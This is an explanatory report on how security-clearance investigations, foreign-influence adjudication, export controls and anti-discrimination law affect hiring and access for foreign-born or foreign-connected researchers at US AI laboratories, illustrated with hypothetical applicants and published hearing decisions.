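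Many questions on the existing form cover seven years, some cover ten and others have no time limit, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions*. Applicants must list every home from the last ten years. They must also name three people who know them well. These people should together cover at least seven years of the applicant's life and preferably live in the United States. The Canadian could easily name three such people if he were eligible to apply, but the American might struggle.

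### How investigators check years spent abroad

William Henderson, a retired federal clearance investigator who now advises applicants, writes in ClearanceJobs' *SEAD 4's Deviation Rule* (2026) that US investigators can carry out background investigations in foreign countries only on American military bases. DCSA sometimes sends investigators to the larger bases for several weeks at a time, which helps them investigate soldiers and military contractors but not someone who worked at a technology company in Zurich.

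Even friendly countries restrict what foreign officials may do on their territory. Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code makes it an offence to carry out official acts in Switzerland for a foreign state without permission, so an American investigator who interviewed an applicant's neighbours in Zurich could be breaking the law. Swiss employers and landlords also have no duty to answer US investigators' questions.

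Investigators can ask US embassy staff in certain allied countries to request limited checks from the host government, and they can search Interpol's records through its American office. These enquiries might turn up a conviction or an arrest warrant. They are unlikely to reveal whether the applicant was honest with his employer or had money troubles, which a former colleague might know.

The most useful substitute is a witness who knew the applicant abroad and now lives in the United States. Henderson advises applicants to stay in touch with Americans they meet overseas, and to list their contact details and the dates and nature of the contact in the questionnaire's comment boxes. Former colleagues can confirm employment, classmates can confirm study, and neighbours or roommates can confirm where the applicant lived. One witness rarely knows about all nine years, so an applicant may need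 several who together cover most of them. Friends and relatives who stayed in the United States can also help if they kept in close contact with the applicant.

Phone and video calls might solve much of this problem, since a former manager in London could talk to an investigator without anyone travelling, but Henderson has never seen an investigation report that included a telephone interview with a reference in a foreign country. He thinks a call to an American living overseas might be possible. Investigators do interview some people remotely, though he says they do so less than they did a few years ago. He is describing his own experience, and official figures, if any existed, might differ.

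An older Defense Department rule, *32 C.F.R. Appendix I to Part 154*, described a more active system in which military investigators stationed overseas followed up enquiries for the department's civilian investigative service. They were expected to finish the overseas work for a non-citizen's Limited Access Authorization within 50 days and to report any restrictions the host country had placed on the information. But even under that rule, most investigative work took place in the United States, including when the applicant was abroad.

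Applicants can collect some foreign records themselves. The American could order a criminal-record extract from Switzerland and a police certificate from Britain. He should also have US tax returns for every year abroad, because American citizens generally have to file them wherever they live. These documents would support his account, but investigators would probably still want to speak to people who knew him.

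### China, Russia and Iran

Living in a hostile country does not automatically disqualify an applicant. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, a guide that Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) wrote for the US government, says "There is no country blacklist". But the usual ways of checking foreign residence depend on the host government's help, or at least its tolerance, and American investigators can count on neither in China, Russia or Iran.

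Asking the Chinese police about an applicant can do harm, because Chinese intelligence could learn from the request whom to approach and which relatives to threaten. The same problem arises in Russia. The United States has had no embassy in Iran since the two countries broke off relations in 1980, so American officials have no ordinary way to make such requests there.

Private witnesses in countries such as China and Russia would take a serious risk by talking to US investigators. In 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that does background checks for businesses, and detained five Chinese employees for about two years. Since corporate research can lead to detention, a former neighbour would be unwise to answer questions from a US security agency. A Russian who helped could be prosecuted under a 2022 law against confidential cooperation with foreign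 states, which carries up to eight years in prison.

A reply from one of these governments might also be worthless. Its security services could hide the criminal record of someone they had recruited or invent one for a dissident they wanted to discredit. A clean police certificate from London is decent evidence that the applicant stayed out of trouble in Britain, but one from Tehran is much weaker evidence of good conduct in Iran.

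A foreign government may learn that someone has applied for a clearance even if investigators make no enquiries abroad. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-investigation records covering 21.5 million people. China may therefore already know who applied before the theft and which relatives they listed.

Investigators must rely on evidence from elsewhere, such as interviews with the applicant and with witnesses who have left the country. How much they can learn depends heavily on the employer. Suppose an American spent three years at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Microsoft could confirm his job from its headquarters near Seattle, and some of his colleagues have probably moved to the United States. If he had spent those years at a Chinese university, investigators might have only his account and a diploma.

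### When a gap remains

Adjudicators need positive evidence to grant a clearance, so an applicant with a long unverified period can fail without having done anything wrong. Officials can sometimes grant a deviation to proceed despite the gap, as they can for SCI. Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which has set out the government's thirteen guidelines since 2017, defines two kinds of significant gap that require a deviation. The first is a period of at least six months, within the most recent five years investigated, for which investigators could confirm nothing. In the second, a relevant part of the investigation, such as the employment checks or the financial review, is missing entirely. An applicant whose only former employer refused to cooperate might fall into the second category even if several friends can account for his time.

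Henderson had several clients who wanted government jobs in AI policy or safety and ran into this rule. All were native-born Americans who had gone to Oxford and spent the past four or five years in Britain. He doubts that any agency would grant a deviation when it has no coverage for most of the last five years. He considers a year of study abroad or two years in the Peace Corps more typical, although these can require deviations too. Henderson does not say in his article whether the Oxford students eventually received clearances.

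If an agency refuses to grant a deviation, the applicant may have to wait while the unverified years recede into the past. Suppose investigators can verify nothing about the American's time in Europe but everything since his return. If he has been home for *t* years, where *t* is less than 5, then

unverified time within the last five years = 5 − *t* years

The unverified part of his last five years falls below six months only after he has been home for four and a half years. He could shorten the wait by finding witnesses for part of his time abroad. If a former colleague now in California can vouch for his last two years in London, the unverified period ends two years earlier, and the wait drops to two and a half years.

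It's unclear how willing the Defense Department would be to grant such exceptions to laboratory staff. It used to refuse conditions and waivers, two related exceptions, in contractors' cases because it believed it had no express authority to grant them. According to ClearanceJobs, SEAD 4 does not bar the department from granting them.

No minimum period of US residence appears to apply to every clearance, but some agencies set one for their own jobs. US Customs and Border Protection, for instance, generally requires applicants for officer positions to have lived mainly in the United States for three of the last five years, with exceptions for some people who were abroad on government or military service. The American would not meet this requirement because he has only just come home. But it applies to the agency's own recruits, so it would not stop him from seeking a clearance through a laboratory.

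### What the official figures show

No published data compare applicants who have lived abroad with those who have not. DCSA does not publish how long overseas activity delays a case or how many applicants fail because of gaps. The government's timing reports break cases down by tier but not by foreign residence.

The reports did become more useful in 2026. From the April–June quarter officials began to count every case, including the slowest tenth. The Performance Accountability Council reports that initial investigations in the High tier took 67 days on average when it counted only the fastest 90 percent, and 82 days when it counted all of them. If *s* is the average for the slowest tenth, then

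82 = 0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × *s*

so *s* is about 217 days, more than three times the average for the rest. The same calculation gives about 129 days for the Moderate tier, compared with 49 for the faster cases. People land in the slowest tenth for many reasons, including debts and criminal records, so 217 days is not an estimate for the American. It does show how little the usual average can tell an applicant with a complicated history. These figures also exclude adjudication.

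### The American from Zurich and the citizen from Wuhan

Suppose the researcher born in Wuhan has lived in California for the past fifteen years. Naturalized citizens like her go through the same application process as native-born citizens, according to ClearanceJobs' *Naturalized citizens and personnel security clearances*. Nearly all the places investigators need to check are within driving distance of one another. California police can search ten years of records, her employers can confirm her jobs, and investigators can interview her neighbours in person. The US government also holds her naturalization file, which includes her birth details and earlier addresses.

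Investigators would find some parts of her life harder to check, especially visits to her parents. They could compare her account with her passport and US border records, but could not safely question the people she met in China. These trips would probably not leave a six-month gap in the investigation, since she was living and working in California throughout.

The American's prospects depend on whom he worked for. If he spent all nine years with the European offices of an American company, its headquarters could confirm his employment, and several colleagues may have since moved back to the United States. He might avoid a significant gap, though his case would probably take longer than hers. If he worked for a Swiss startup that has closed and then for a small British one, and his friends are all European, he could need a deviation that no agency wants to grant.

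Adjudicators would also have to assess his foreign friends and finances, and her parents in China, and she may well find that stage harder. But she would reach it with a complete file. The laboratory could put her forward now, while in the worst case it might have to wait more than four years before investigators could complete his file.

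## How family, property and loyalties abroad are judged

A citizen with parents in China will find it hard to get a clearance if the government objects to those ties, even if nobody doubts her loyalty. A second passport from a friendly country is much less of a problem. Adjudicators assess family ties and second passports under two of the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4. Guideline B covers foreign influence, the risk that someone abroad could pressure or tempt the applicant. Guideline C covers foreign preference, behaviour that suggests the applicant favours another country over the United States.

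### Guideline B: foreign influence

Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a foreign contact or interest is a concern if it divides an applicant's allegiance or exposes them to manipulation or coercion. Adjudicators should consider the country involved, including whether it targets Americans to obtain secrets or has links to terrorism.

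The guideline lists nine conditions that can count against an applicant. Five are especially relevant to AI researchers:

- contact with a relative, friend or colleague who is a citizen or resident of another country, if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or coercion
- ties to a foreign person, group or government that the applicant might want to help by passing on information or technology
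- living with someone, whatever their citizenship, if the relationship creates a heightened risk
- substantial business, financial or property interests abroad
- failure to report a foreign association when the rules require it

The other four concern links to foreign intelligence services, foreigners' attempts to make the applicant vulnerable, counterintelligence information, and compromising conduct, especially abroad.

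Six conditions can count in the applicant's favour. The applicant may be unlikely to have to choose between a foreign contact and the United States. Their foreign ties may be minimal, or their American ties so deep that they would put US interests first. The contact may be casual and infrequent, or part of approved government business. The applicant may have reported foreign contacts promptly. Property abroad may be too small or routine to give anyone leverage over the applicant.

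### Guideline C: dual citizenship and foreign passports

Under Guideline C, holding a second citizenship, applying for one or using its rights does not by itself disqualify anyone. The government also needs objective evidence of a conflict with US national interests or an attempt at concealment. Acquiring another citizenship can still prompt questions because it is on the list of potentially disqualifying conditions.

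Other conditions that count against an applicant include hiding a foreign passport, entering or leaving the United States without using a US passport, working for a foreign government or army, and taking steps to give up US citizenship. It helps if the applicant got the second citizenship through birth or parentage, used it only before becoming a US citizen, or holds it in a low-risk country.

The 2005 guidelines were stricter. Using a foreign citizenship could disqualify an applicant, and holding a current foreign passport counted as using it. ClearanceJobs (2017) described the rewriting of Guideline C as the only major change in the new directive, and reported that from 8 June 2017 people with clearances could keep foreign passports and use them within limits, a policy that had previously applied only to SCI. The Department of Energy (2017) adopted the same guidelines for its own clearances.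 They appear not to have been revised since, and judges were still applying the 2017 text in July 2026.

If the hypothetical Canadian became a US citizen, he could therefore probably keep his Canadian passport. Mathew Tully, a lawyer who represents clearance holders, says in EIN Presswire's *Newly Expanded Canadian Citizenship Law Could Impact U.S. Security Clearance Holders* (2026) that close allies like Canada raise little concern, and that concealing a citizenship is riskier than having one. Concealment can lead to a charge under Guideline E (personal conduct), which he considers much harder to overcome. His remarks come from a press release promoting his firm, but they fit the directive's text.

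The researcher born in Wuhan lost her Chinese nationality when she naturalized, so her difficulties would come under Guideline B.

### Three decisions from 2026

When adjudicators object to a contractor's employee, they send a statement of reasons. The employee can answer it and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. Either side can appeal the result to a three-judge board. The office publishes its decisions without the applicants' names.

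The closest published match to the Wuhan researcher is a Chinese-born mechanical engineer who worked for a US government contractor. Harvey (2026) refused him a clearance on 2 July in *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*. The engineer had come to the United States as a student in 2006, earned a doctorate and become a citizen in 2022. His wife and three daughters were also citizens, the couple owned a home in the United States, and he had no property or bank account in China. His supervisor called him one of the company's top employees.

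The engineer called or texted his parents in China once or twice a week, and had visited the country four times since 2018. His mother had retired from a hospital's front desk, and his father, who had suffered a stroke, was a retired government clerk. Harvey reasoned that the Chinese government could pressure the engineer through them, for instance by stopping a pension. He found that the engineer's American ties were strong but did not outweigh this risk, and emphasized that he was not questioning the man's loyalty.

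The government had also listed the engineer's parents-in-law, who were Chinese citizens too. Harvey found that they no longer raised a concern because they had moved to the United States and become permanent residents.

Three weeks earlier, in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, Hale (2026) had granted a clearance to a Spanish-born professor of semiconductor technology. The professor's foreign connections looked more extensive than the engineer's. He kept his Spanish passport, advised a Spanish ministry's research institute, and had co-owned two American companies with former doctoral students from China. He also saw his parents in Spain about twice a year, but the charges did not mention them.

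The government offered no evidence that Spain posed a heightened risk, and the professor's business ties to the students had weakened. One student had left the first company, and the other had cut the professor's stake in the second from 30 percent to 5 percent. After his hearing, the professor also resigned from two Spanish advisory boards. Hale noted that the professor had no family in a high-risk country who could be used to pressure him.

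The third case shows that being born in America is not enough to qualify for a clearance. The applicant in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026) was born in America, grew up in Taiwan and returned to America for college in 2018. He worked for a defence contractor. His parents in Taiwan were retired and had no government connections. He spoke to his mother every week and his father every month, and in 2023 he went back to Taiwan for about four months of compulsory military service.

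A judge granted one applicant a clearance in December 2025, but the government appealed and the Appeal Board reversed the decision the following February. The board held that the obscurity of an applicant's relatives is not a meaningful measure of risk. It also found that he had not shown deep ties to the United States, where he had a sister and a job but few assets. The board said his character was not at issue.

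Even successful applicants can wait years for a decision. The professor waited nearly three years after applying, the engineer about eighteen months, and the Taiwanese American more than three years. By then, a laboratory would probably have replaced the model it wanted them to evaluate.

Foreign preference seems easier to overcome than foreign influence. Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00962*, resolved the foreign-preference concerns in the applicant's favour but still refused a clearance because of foreign influence. Foreman (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*, found that the government had not established any concern about preference, but that the applicant had not overcome the concerns about influence.

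### How much the country matters

The country where a relative lives affects both whether the relative creates a risk and how much evidence the applicant needs to overcome it. Harvey explained that a "heightened risk" must exceed the normal risk of having a family member living under any foreign government. If the US government establishes a heightened risk, the applicant must show that granting the clearance would still be clearly consistent with national security. Applicants with relatives in a hostile country have a "very heavy burden". A country can count as hostile without being at war with the United States if its policies consistently threaten US security. Judges trace this approach partly to *Egan*, in which the Supreme Court mentioned relatives in a hostile country as a reason to refuse a clearance.

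The Appeal Board has reversed clearances for people with relatives in Hong Kong and Russia. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00963*, Harvey (2026) denied a clearance to another applicant with ties to Russia in April 2026, and the board upheld the denial in June. In an undated case, a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals denied a clearance to an applicant who had relatives, a friend and financial interests in Iraq.

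Many years in the United States may not outweigh a tie to China. In *ISCR Case No. 16-03625*, Lynch (2018) refused a clearance to a man who had arrived in 1985 and been a citizen for about twenty years. The man was in frequent contact with his father and two sisters in China and visited them almost every year. In *ISCR Case No. 20-01188*, Matchinski (2022) ruled against an applicant because of his family ties to China through his spouse.

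Some applicants with Chinese ties win clearances, at least at first. In one case, the US government alleged that an applicant's wife was a Chinese citizen and worked for the Chinese government. A judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals granted the clearance in December 2025, and the US government appealed.

Ties to a friendly country can also make a case difficult. Taiwan is an American partner, but the evidence against the Taiwanese American included illegal exports of US technology to Taiwan as well as the military threat from China. Hale, who approved the Spanish professor, wrote that friendly nations have also spied on the United States.

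ClearanceJobs has argued from three 2020 cases involving people of Pakistani origin that country of origin probably matters less than applicants think. This is plausible if "origin" means birthplace, since the engineer's Chinese-born parents-in-law stopped being a problem once they lived in America. It is much less convincing for an applicant whose parents still live in China.

### Denial rates and uneven treatment

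No agency appears to publish how many applicants with foreign relatives it denies, or to break down denials by country. The best available figures count the grounds in cases where a clearance had already been denied. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* cites an official letter on 486 contractor employees who were denied clearances in 2017. ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Denials for the First Quarter of 2018 Sees Slight Uptick* counts the grounds in 150 appeals against denials.

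| Ground | 486 denials in 2017 | 150 appeals, January–March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial considerations | 378 | 100 |
| Personal conduct | 102 | 43 |
| Foreign influence | 33 | 21 |
| Foreign preference | 23 | 6 |

Foreign influence featured in 7 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second, far behind money problems in both. These shares don't show how great an obstacle foreign relatives are for the people who have them, because the letter does not give the number of applicants. If the 33 people refused over foreign influence came from 100 applicants with worrying foreign ties, a third of such applicants were refused, compared with about one in 300 if they came from 10,000. The letter also covers only people who had received an interim decision between 2014 and 2016, and some cases involved several grounds.

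The overall figures are not much help either. Jones reports that the Defense Department's main adjudication office closed 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or about 0.2 percent. But those cases include checks on people who already had clearances and decisions that did not concern clearances.

The published hearings are an even less representative sample. According to *DOHA Hearings*, a guide for applicants, they mainly cover employees of contractors and exclude soldiers, the Defense Department's civilian staff and decisions on access to SCI. Applicants who win approval at the first review or withdraw never reach a hearing. Adjudicators may therefore have approved many people with parents in China who don't appear in the published decisions. These decisions are better evidence of what happens after the government objects.

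Some evidence might point to uneven treatment of ties to different countries. Sheldon Cohen, a lawyer who specializes in clearances, found 47 published decisions involving Israel between 1996 and February 2006, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Influence, Israel and the Security Clearance Process*. Judges granted 18 clearances and refused 29. Cohen thought the number of Israeli cases was unusually large, which may be because adjudicators were especially suspicious of ties to Israel or because people with such ties were unusually common in the defence industry. The totals also cannot show whether an applicant with the same ties to France would have done better.

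Directive 4 repeats the 1995 order's ban on discrimination by national origin, and the decisions focus on relatives and other current ties. But the rules will still burden first-generation immigrants most, because they are the most likely to have parents abroad.

### The researcher from Wuhan

Suppose the researcher calls her parents every week, owns a flat in Wuhan that her grandmother left her, and sometimes hears from a former classmate who now works at a Chinese state laboratory.

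The calls would hurt her most. The Appeal Board has treated contact every two or three months as frequent, and it presumes that contact with close family is not casual. Calling less often would not solve the problem, because the risk comes from the close relationship itself. In another case from February 2026, an applicant's wife had cut back on calls to her parents to improve his chances, and the board said this motive undermined any credit for the reduction.

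The flat is a smaller problem. If it is worth $150,000 and she has $3 million in American assets, it equals only 5 percent of those assets, so she could argue that nobody could use it to put much pressure on her. The Chinese-born engineer expected to inherit a flat worth $100,000 to $150,000, and the government did not list it among the charges against him. Like him, she could also offer to sell the flat.

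How much the classmate matters depends on what the two friends talk about. A greeting each New Year is probably casual, but a joint paper would not be, and it would be alarming if the classmate asked about her employer's models. The researcher should disclose the friendship whenever the rules or the questionnaire require it. In one Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals case, the government objected to an applicant's uncle, aunt and four friends in China, and separately alleged that the applicant had deliberately failed to report them. A judge refused the clearance in December 2025, and the applicant appealed. If the friendship became a problem, the researcher could end it, and a judge might give her credit for that. Hale gave the professor credit for his resignations even though they came after the hearing.

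Her fifteen years in California, her career and any family she has in the United States would all help, but the engineer had similar advantages and lost. The change most likely to help would be her parents moving to the United States as permanent residents. She can sponsor them as a citizen, though they might not want to leave home.

Her value to the laboratory probably would not get her a clearance either. Harvey accepted that the engineer's skills made him "a great asset to the United States" but still denied him a clearance. She is also unlikely to get an exception, because the Defense Department's conditional clearances cover only five of the thirteen guidelines, according to Jones, and foreign influence is not one of them.

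Much would still depend on the first adjudicator, because the guidelines set no limit on calls and no formula for weighing parents in Wuhan against a life in California. The adjudicator could decide her American ties are strong enough and approve her without issuing a statement of reasons. That is probably her best chance, since the published decisions suggest she would likely lose at a hearing.

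## Who counts as a foreign person under export-control and employment law

Most frontier AI research is unclassified, so export controls and employment law, rather than clearance rules, determine who may work on it. A Canadian with a green card cannot get a clearance, but export-control law treats him like an American, and a laboratory that refuses to hire green-card holders may be breaking employment law.

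### The definition

The Export Control Reform Act, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual". Protected individuals include refugees and people granted asylum. The State Department's rules on weapons use nearly the same definition in *§ 120.63 Foreign person*, published by eCFR.

A green card therefore takes a researcher outside export controls on foreign persons. If 150 of the 325 non-citizens in the middle case for the 1,000-researcher laboratory are permanent residents or refugees, those controls would affect only the other 175.

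| Researcher | Can get a clearance? | Foreign person for export control? | Protected against citizenship discrimination in hiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized citizen born in Wuhan | Yes, if she passes the investigation | No | Yes |
| Canadian with a green card | No | No | Only if he applies for citizenship in time |
| Chinese citizen on an O-1 visa | No | Yes | Not by the main federal law |
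| American back from Europe | Yes, if he passes the investigation | No | Yes |

### Deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover commercial goods and technology with possible military uses. Under these regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. According to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), a conversation or a look at equipment can count as a release.

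A company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign person only if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's country. If a chip design requires a licence for China but not for Canada, a laboratory could show it to a Canadian on a work visa without a licence, but would need one before showing it to a Chinese researcher on a work visa.

For people who have changed countries, the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which predate 2013 but are still on its website, give the example of an Indian who becomes a British citizen. BIS treats him as British, even if he keeps his Indian citizenship. If his status is unclear, officials look at his family, professional and financial ties.

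A foreign researcher's employer can also affect whether a licence is needed. An American company may hire a former employee of an organization on the Entity List, a US government list of restricted foreign organizations, and needs a licence only to share technology controlled for export to that person's country. But if the person is on sabbatical and still employed by the listed organization, BIS treats sharing any technology with them as transferring it to that organization. The company then needs a licence even for technology it could otherwise share freely. The same rule would apply to a visiting researcher on leave from a listed Chinese university.

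Each licence application covers one person. The laboratory would have to send BIS the Chinese researcher's passport, visa, work authorization and résumé. The résumé must cover her education, jobs, publications and military service, explain any gaps, and list every citizenship she holds. The laboratory must also describe exactly what technology she would see and how it would prevent other foreign persons from gaining access.

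BIS's policy is to approve these applications if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. The researcher must promise in writing not to pass the technology on without permission, and the company must report each year on her job and immigration status. The licence becomes invalid if her visa or work authorization lapses. If she gets a green card, she no longer needs a licence.

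### Weapons data and Chinese nationals

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the technical data needed to design, make or use them. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the regulations, which are stricter than the Commerce rules in two ways that matter for foreign researchers.

First, they consider past citizenships. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a release under ITAR counts as an export to every country where the foreign person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. If the Chinese researcher became a Canadian citizen while working in the United States on a visa, Commerce would treat her as Canadian, but the State Department would still treat a release to her as an export to China.

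Second, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. A good résumé and careful safeguards might win the researcher a Commerce licence, but they would very probably not get her access to ITAR technical data. The researcher born in Wuhan, by contrast, is a US citizen and therefore not a foreign person, so her former Chinese nationality is irrelevant under these rules.

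Section 126.18 of ITAR puts more weight on conduct. It allows some transfers to employees of other nationalities if their employer screens them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. Just Security presents this as a model for vetting at American laboratories. However, the provision covers the staff of foreign organizations already authorized to receive the data, so it would not let a laboratory in San Francisco show missile designs to the Chinese researcher.

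### Model weights

The Commerce Control List, the government's list of controlled commercial items, no longer appears to have an entry specifically for model weights. It had one for almost two years, but the government never enforced it.

The Biden administration added the entry in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that it covered the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a level that BIS believed no model had yet reached. Companies would have needed a licence to export such weights to any country. The entry did not cover published weights. The rule also exempted some deemed exports, so some foreign employees could probably have kept working with the covered weights even if the government had enforced it.

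In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and removed the entry for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The replacement restricts advanced chips and the use of foreign data centers by companies based in China and some other countries. It does not seem to restrict a Chinese engineer who works for an American laboratory.

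Foreign employees may still lose their access, because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to one company, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. A laboratory may also hold other controlled technology, such as chip designs.

### Whether a model's answers can be controlled

A model's answers may also be subject to export controls. ITAR and the Commerce rules define controlled information by its content, so a working design for a missile guidance system could be controlled whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Researchers from the Law Reform Institute argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that current models can already produce such information.

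The team tested publicly available models from four leading US developers on several categories of weapons, with help from an expert who had classified items for DDTC. They asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that the team judged likely to be ITAR technical data.

Neither set of rules controls information that is already public, and models learn largely from public text. But the researchers argue that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that answering one user does not amount to publishing. ITAR also recognizes only certain ways of making information public, so some text that is freely available online may not count as public.

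The legal argument seems sound, but the tests are limited evidence of how often the problem arises. The team did not build any of the designs to check whether they worked. It also kept the weapon categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. According to the article, neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs.

The uncertainty matters more inside a laboratory than outside it, because staff may use models that are more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. If the Chinese researcher asked an unreleased model how to fix a radar design and its answer contained controlled technical data, the laboratory could have exported that data to China. It could face civil penalties even if no one intended the export. The risk is small if she is testing the model's French grammar, but considerable if her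 job is to find out whether it can design weapons.

### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have employed foreign persons near controlled technology for decades. They do so under technology control plans, which set out who may see the technology and how the organization will keep everyone else away from it. BIS looks for six elements in a plan:

- *Management commitment to export compliance.* A senior manager should be responsible for the plan and able to delay work that would break it. At an AI laboratory, this could mean postponing an evaluation until the company has a licence for one of the testers.
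- *A physical security plan.* The company keeps people without authorization out of rooms where they could see or overhear controlled information. Locking a server room is not enough if engineers discuss its contents in an open office.
- *An information security plan.* Most companies can restrict folders and record who opens each file. A model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, so Just Security recommends that laboratories record the questions staff put to internal models and the answers they get.
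- *Personnel screening.* The company checks each person's citizenship and immigration status and looks for their name on government lists of restricted parties. It can investigate further if a job gives access to especially dangerous information.
- *Training and awareness.* Staff need to know which technology is controlled and which colleagues may not see it. An engineer who pastes restricted code into a team chat could otherwise export it to three countries at once.
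- *Self-evaluation.* The company audits its own compliance, for instance by checking that people who changed projects lost their old access. Good records also help if it has to report a violation.

A plan is mainly meant to confine controlled technology to a few roles, so that the laboratory does not need a licence for every foreign employee. It does not replace a licence where one is required. Under such a plan, the Chinese researcher could work on most of a model without a licence, provided she had no access to the parts that required one.

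### Citizenship and national-origin discrimination

Export controls restrict what a company may show a foreign person, but they do not restrict whom it may hire. BIS states this directly in its guidance. DDTC makes the same point about ITAR in a footnote to its licensing guidelines, and reminds employers that federal law prohibits discrimination based on citizenship status or national origin. Export Law Blog called the footnote "oddly vague", with some justification, since it does not explain how an employer should comply with both export controls and anti-discrimination law.

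Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, employers with more than three employees may not discriminate by citizenship status when they hire, recruit or fire "protected individuals", including citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. The law also covers national-origin discrimination by small employers, while Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers larger ones.

Permanent residents lose their protection against citizenship discrimination if they do not apply to naturalize within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens after five years with a green card. A Canadian who has held a green card for seven years and never applied has therefore lost that protection. He is still not a foreign person under export-control law, because all permanent residents are exempt.

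An employer may require citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. This exception covers jobs that need a security clearance, but not jobs that merely involve export-controlled technology, since permanent residents and refugees can do that work without a licence. An employer may also prefer a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen, but only when comparing individual candidates, which does not justify a citizens-only policy.

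The statute covers hiring and firing but not ordinary assignments. If a laboratory kept the Canadian on its staff but barred him from an unclassified project because he was not a citizen, he would probably have to rely on another law. One possibility is 42 U.S.C. 1981, a post-Civil War civil-rights law that gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that this law prohibits citizenship discrimination, and in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024) it held that this includes discrimination against US citizens. The Chinese researcher could try the same argument, although she is not a protected individual under section 1324b.

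Title VII prohibits national-origin discrimination in hiring, assignments, and pay. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII allows an employer to require citizenship unless the requirement has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. A laboratory that excluded only Chinese citizens would be in a weaker legal position than one that excluded all foreign persons, because its policy would look much more like discrimination against people of Chinese origin.

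Title VII also has a national-security exception. An employer may reject or dismiss someone if the job or its premises are subject to a security requirement under a federal statute or executive order and the person has not met it. This protects a company that dismisses an engineer from a classified job after the government refuses her a clearance, but not a laboratory that relies on a security policy it wrote itself because it feared espionage.

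### The SpaceX case

In the best-known dispute over these rules, the Justice Department accused SpaceX in August 2023 of discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, and of refusing to hire them, between September 2018 and May 2022. SpaceX had claimed in job advertisements and public statements that export controls allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department said this was wrong because the law treats refugees and people with asylum the same as citizens and permanent residents. It alleged that SpaceX had hired only one person with asylum among more than 10,000 new employees.

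SpaceX denied discriminating and sued in Texas, arguing that the Constitution did not allow the department's administrative judges to hear the case. A federal judge halted the proceedings in November 2023. In February 2025, after Trump returned to office, the department moved to drop the case permanently.

No court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law, so the case is not a precedent for restricting jobs to citizens and permanent residents. It shows that enforcement depends on who runs the Justice Department. But workers can bring complaints themselves, so a laboratory that copied SpaceX's alleged policy would still take a legal risk.

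Employers can also face legal claims if they check export status carelessly. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle claims that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents. The company had combined its export check with the form that every US employer uses to confirm a new employee's right to work. A laboratory should keep the two checks separate.

### Background checks in California

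Most frontier laboratories are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act restricts background checks by outside firms. Before ordering a report on someone's character or way of life, an employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and get the person's written permission. The person has a right to request a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, according to Just Security. A company would not want a suspected foreign agent to read its counterintelligence assessment. But the law allows the check. A laboratory could do much of it with its own staff, though it would generally have to share any public records it found.

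Government help with vetting might be another way around the problem. The president's June 2026 memorandum lists it among the things national security agencies can offer AI companies. Officials could keep the sensitive information and give the laboratory only a recommendation. This would protect their sources, but an employee could lose access to her work without the statement of reasons and hearing that contractors' staff can get when the government refuses them a clearance.

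### What a laboratory may do when no clearance is required

A laboratory has considerable freedom to restrict access based on people's jobs and conduct. It may limit model weights to the twenty people who need them, log their activity, and give them all the same background check. It may ask everyone who would handle controlled technology for their export status, and keep foreign persons away from that technology until it has a licence. It could also keep the Chinese researcher off an evaluation that tries to make a model produce weapon designs, because showing them a controlled answer could breach ITAR.

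A laboratory generally may not reserve unclassified jobs for citizens or reject a refugee to avoid export paperwork. It also may not deny a researcher a role because she was born in Wuhan.

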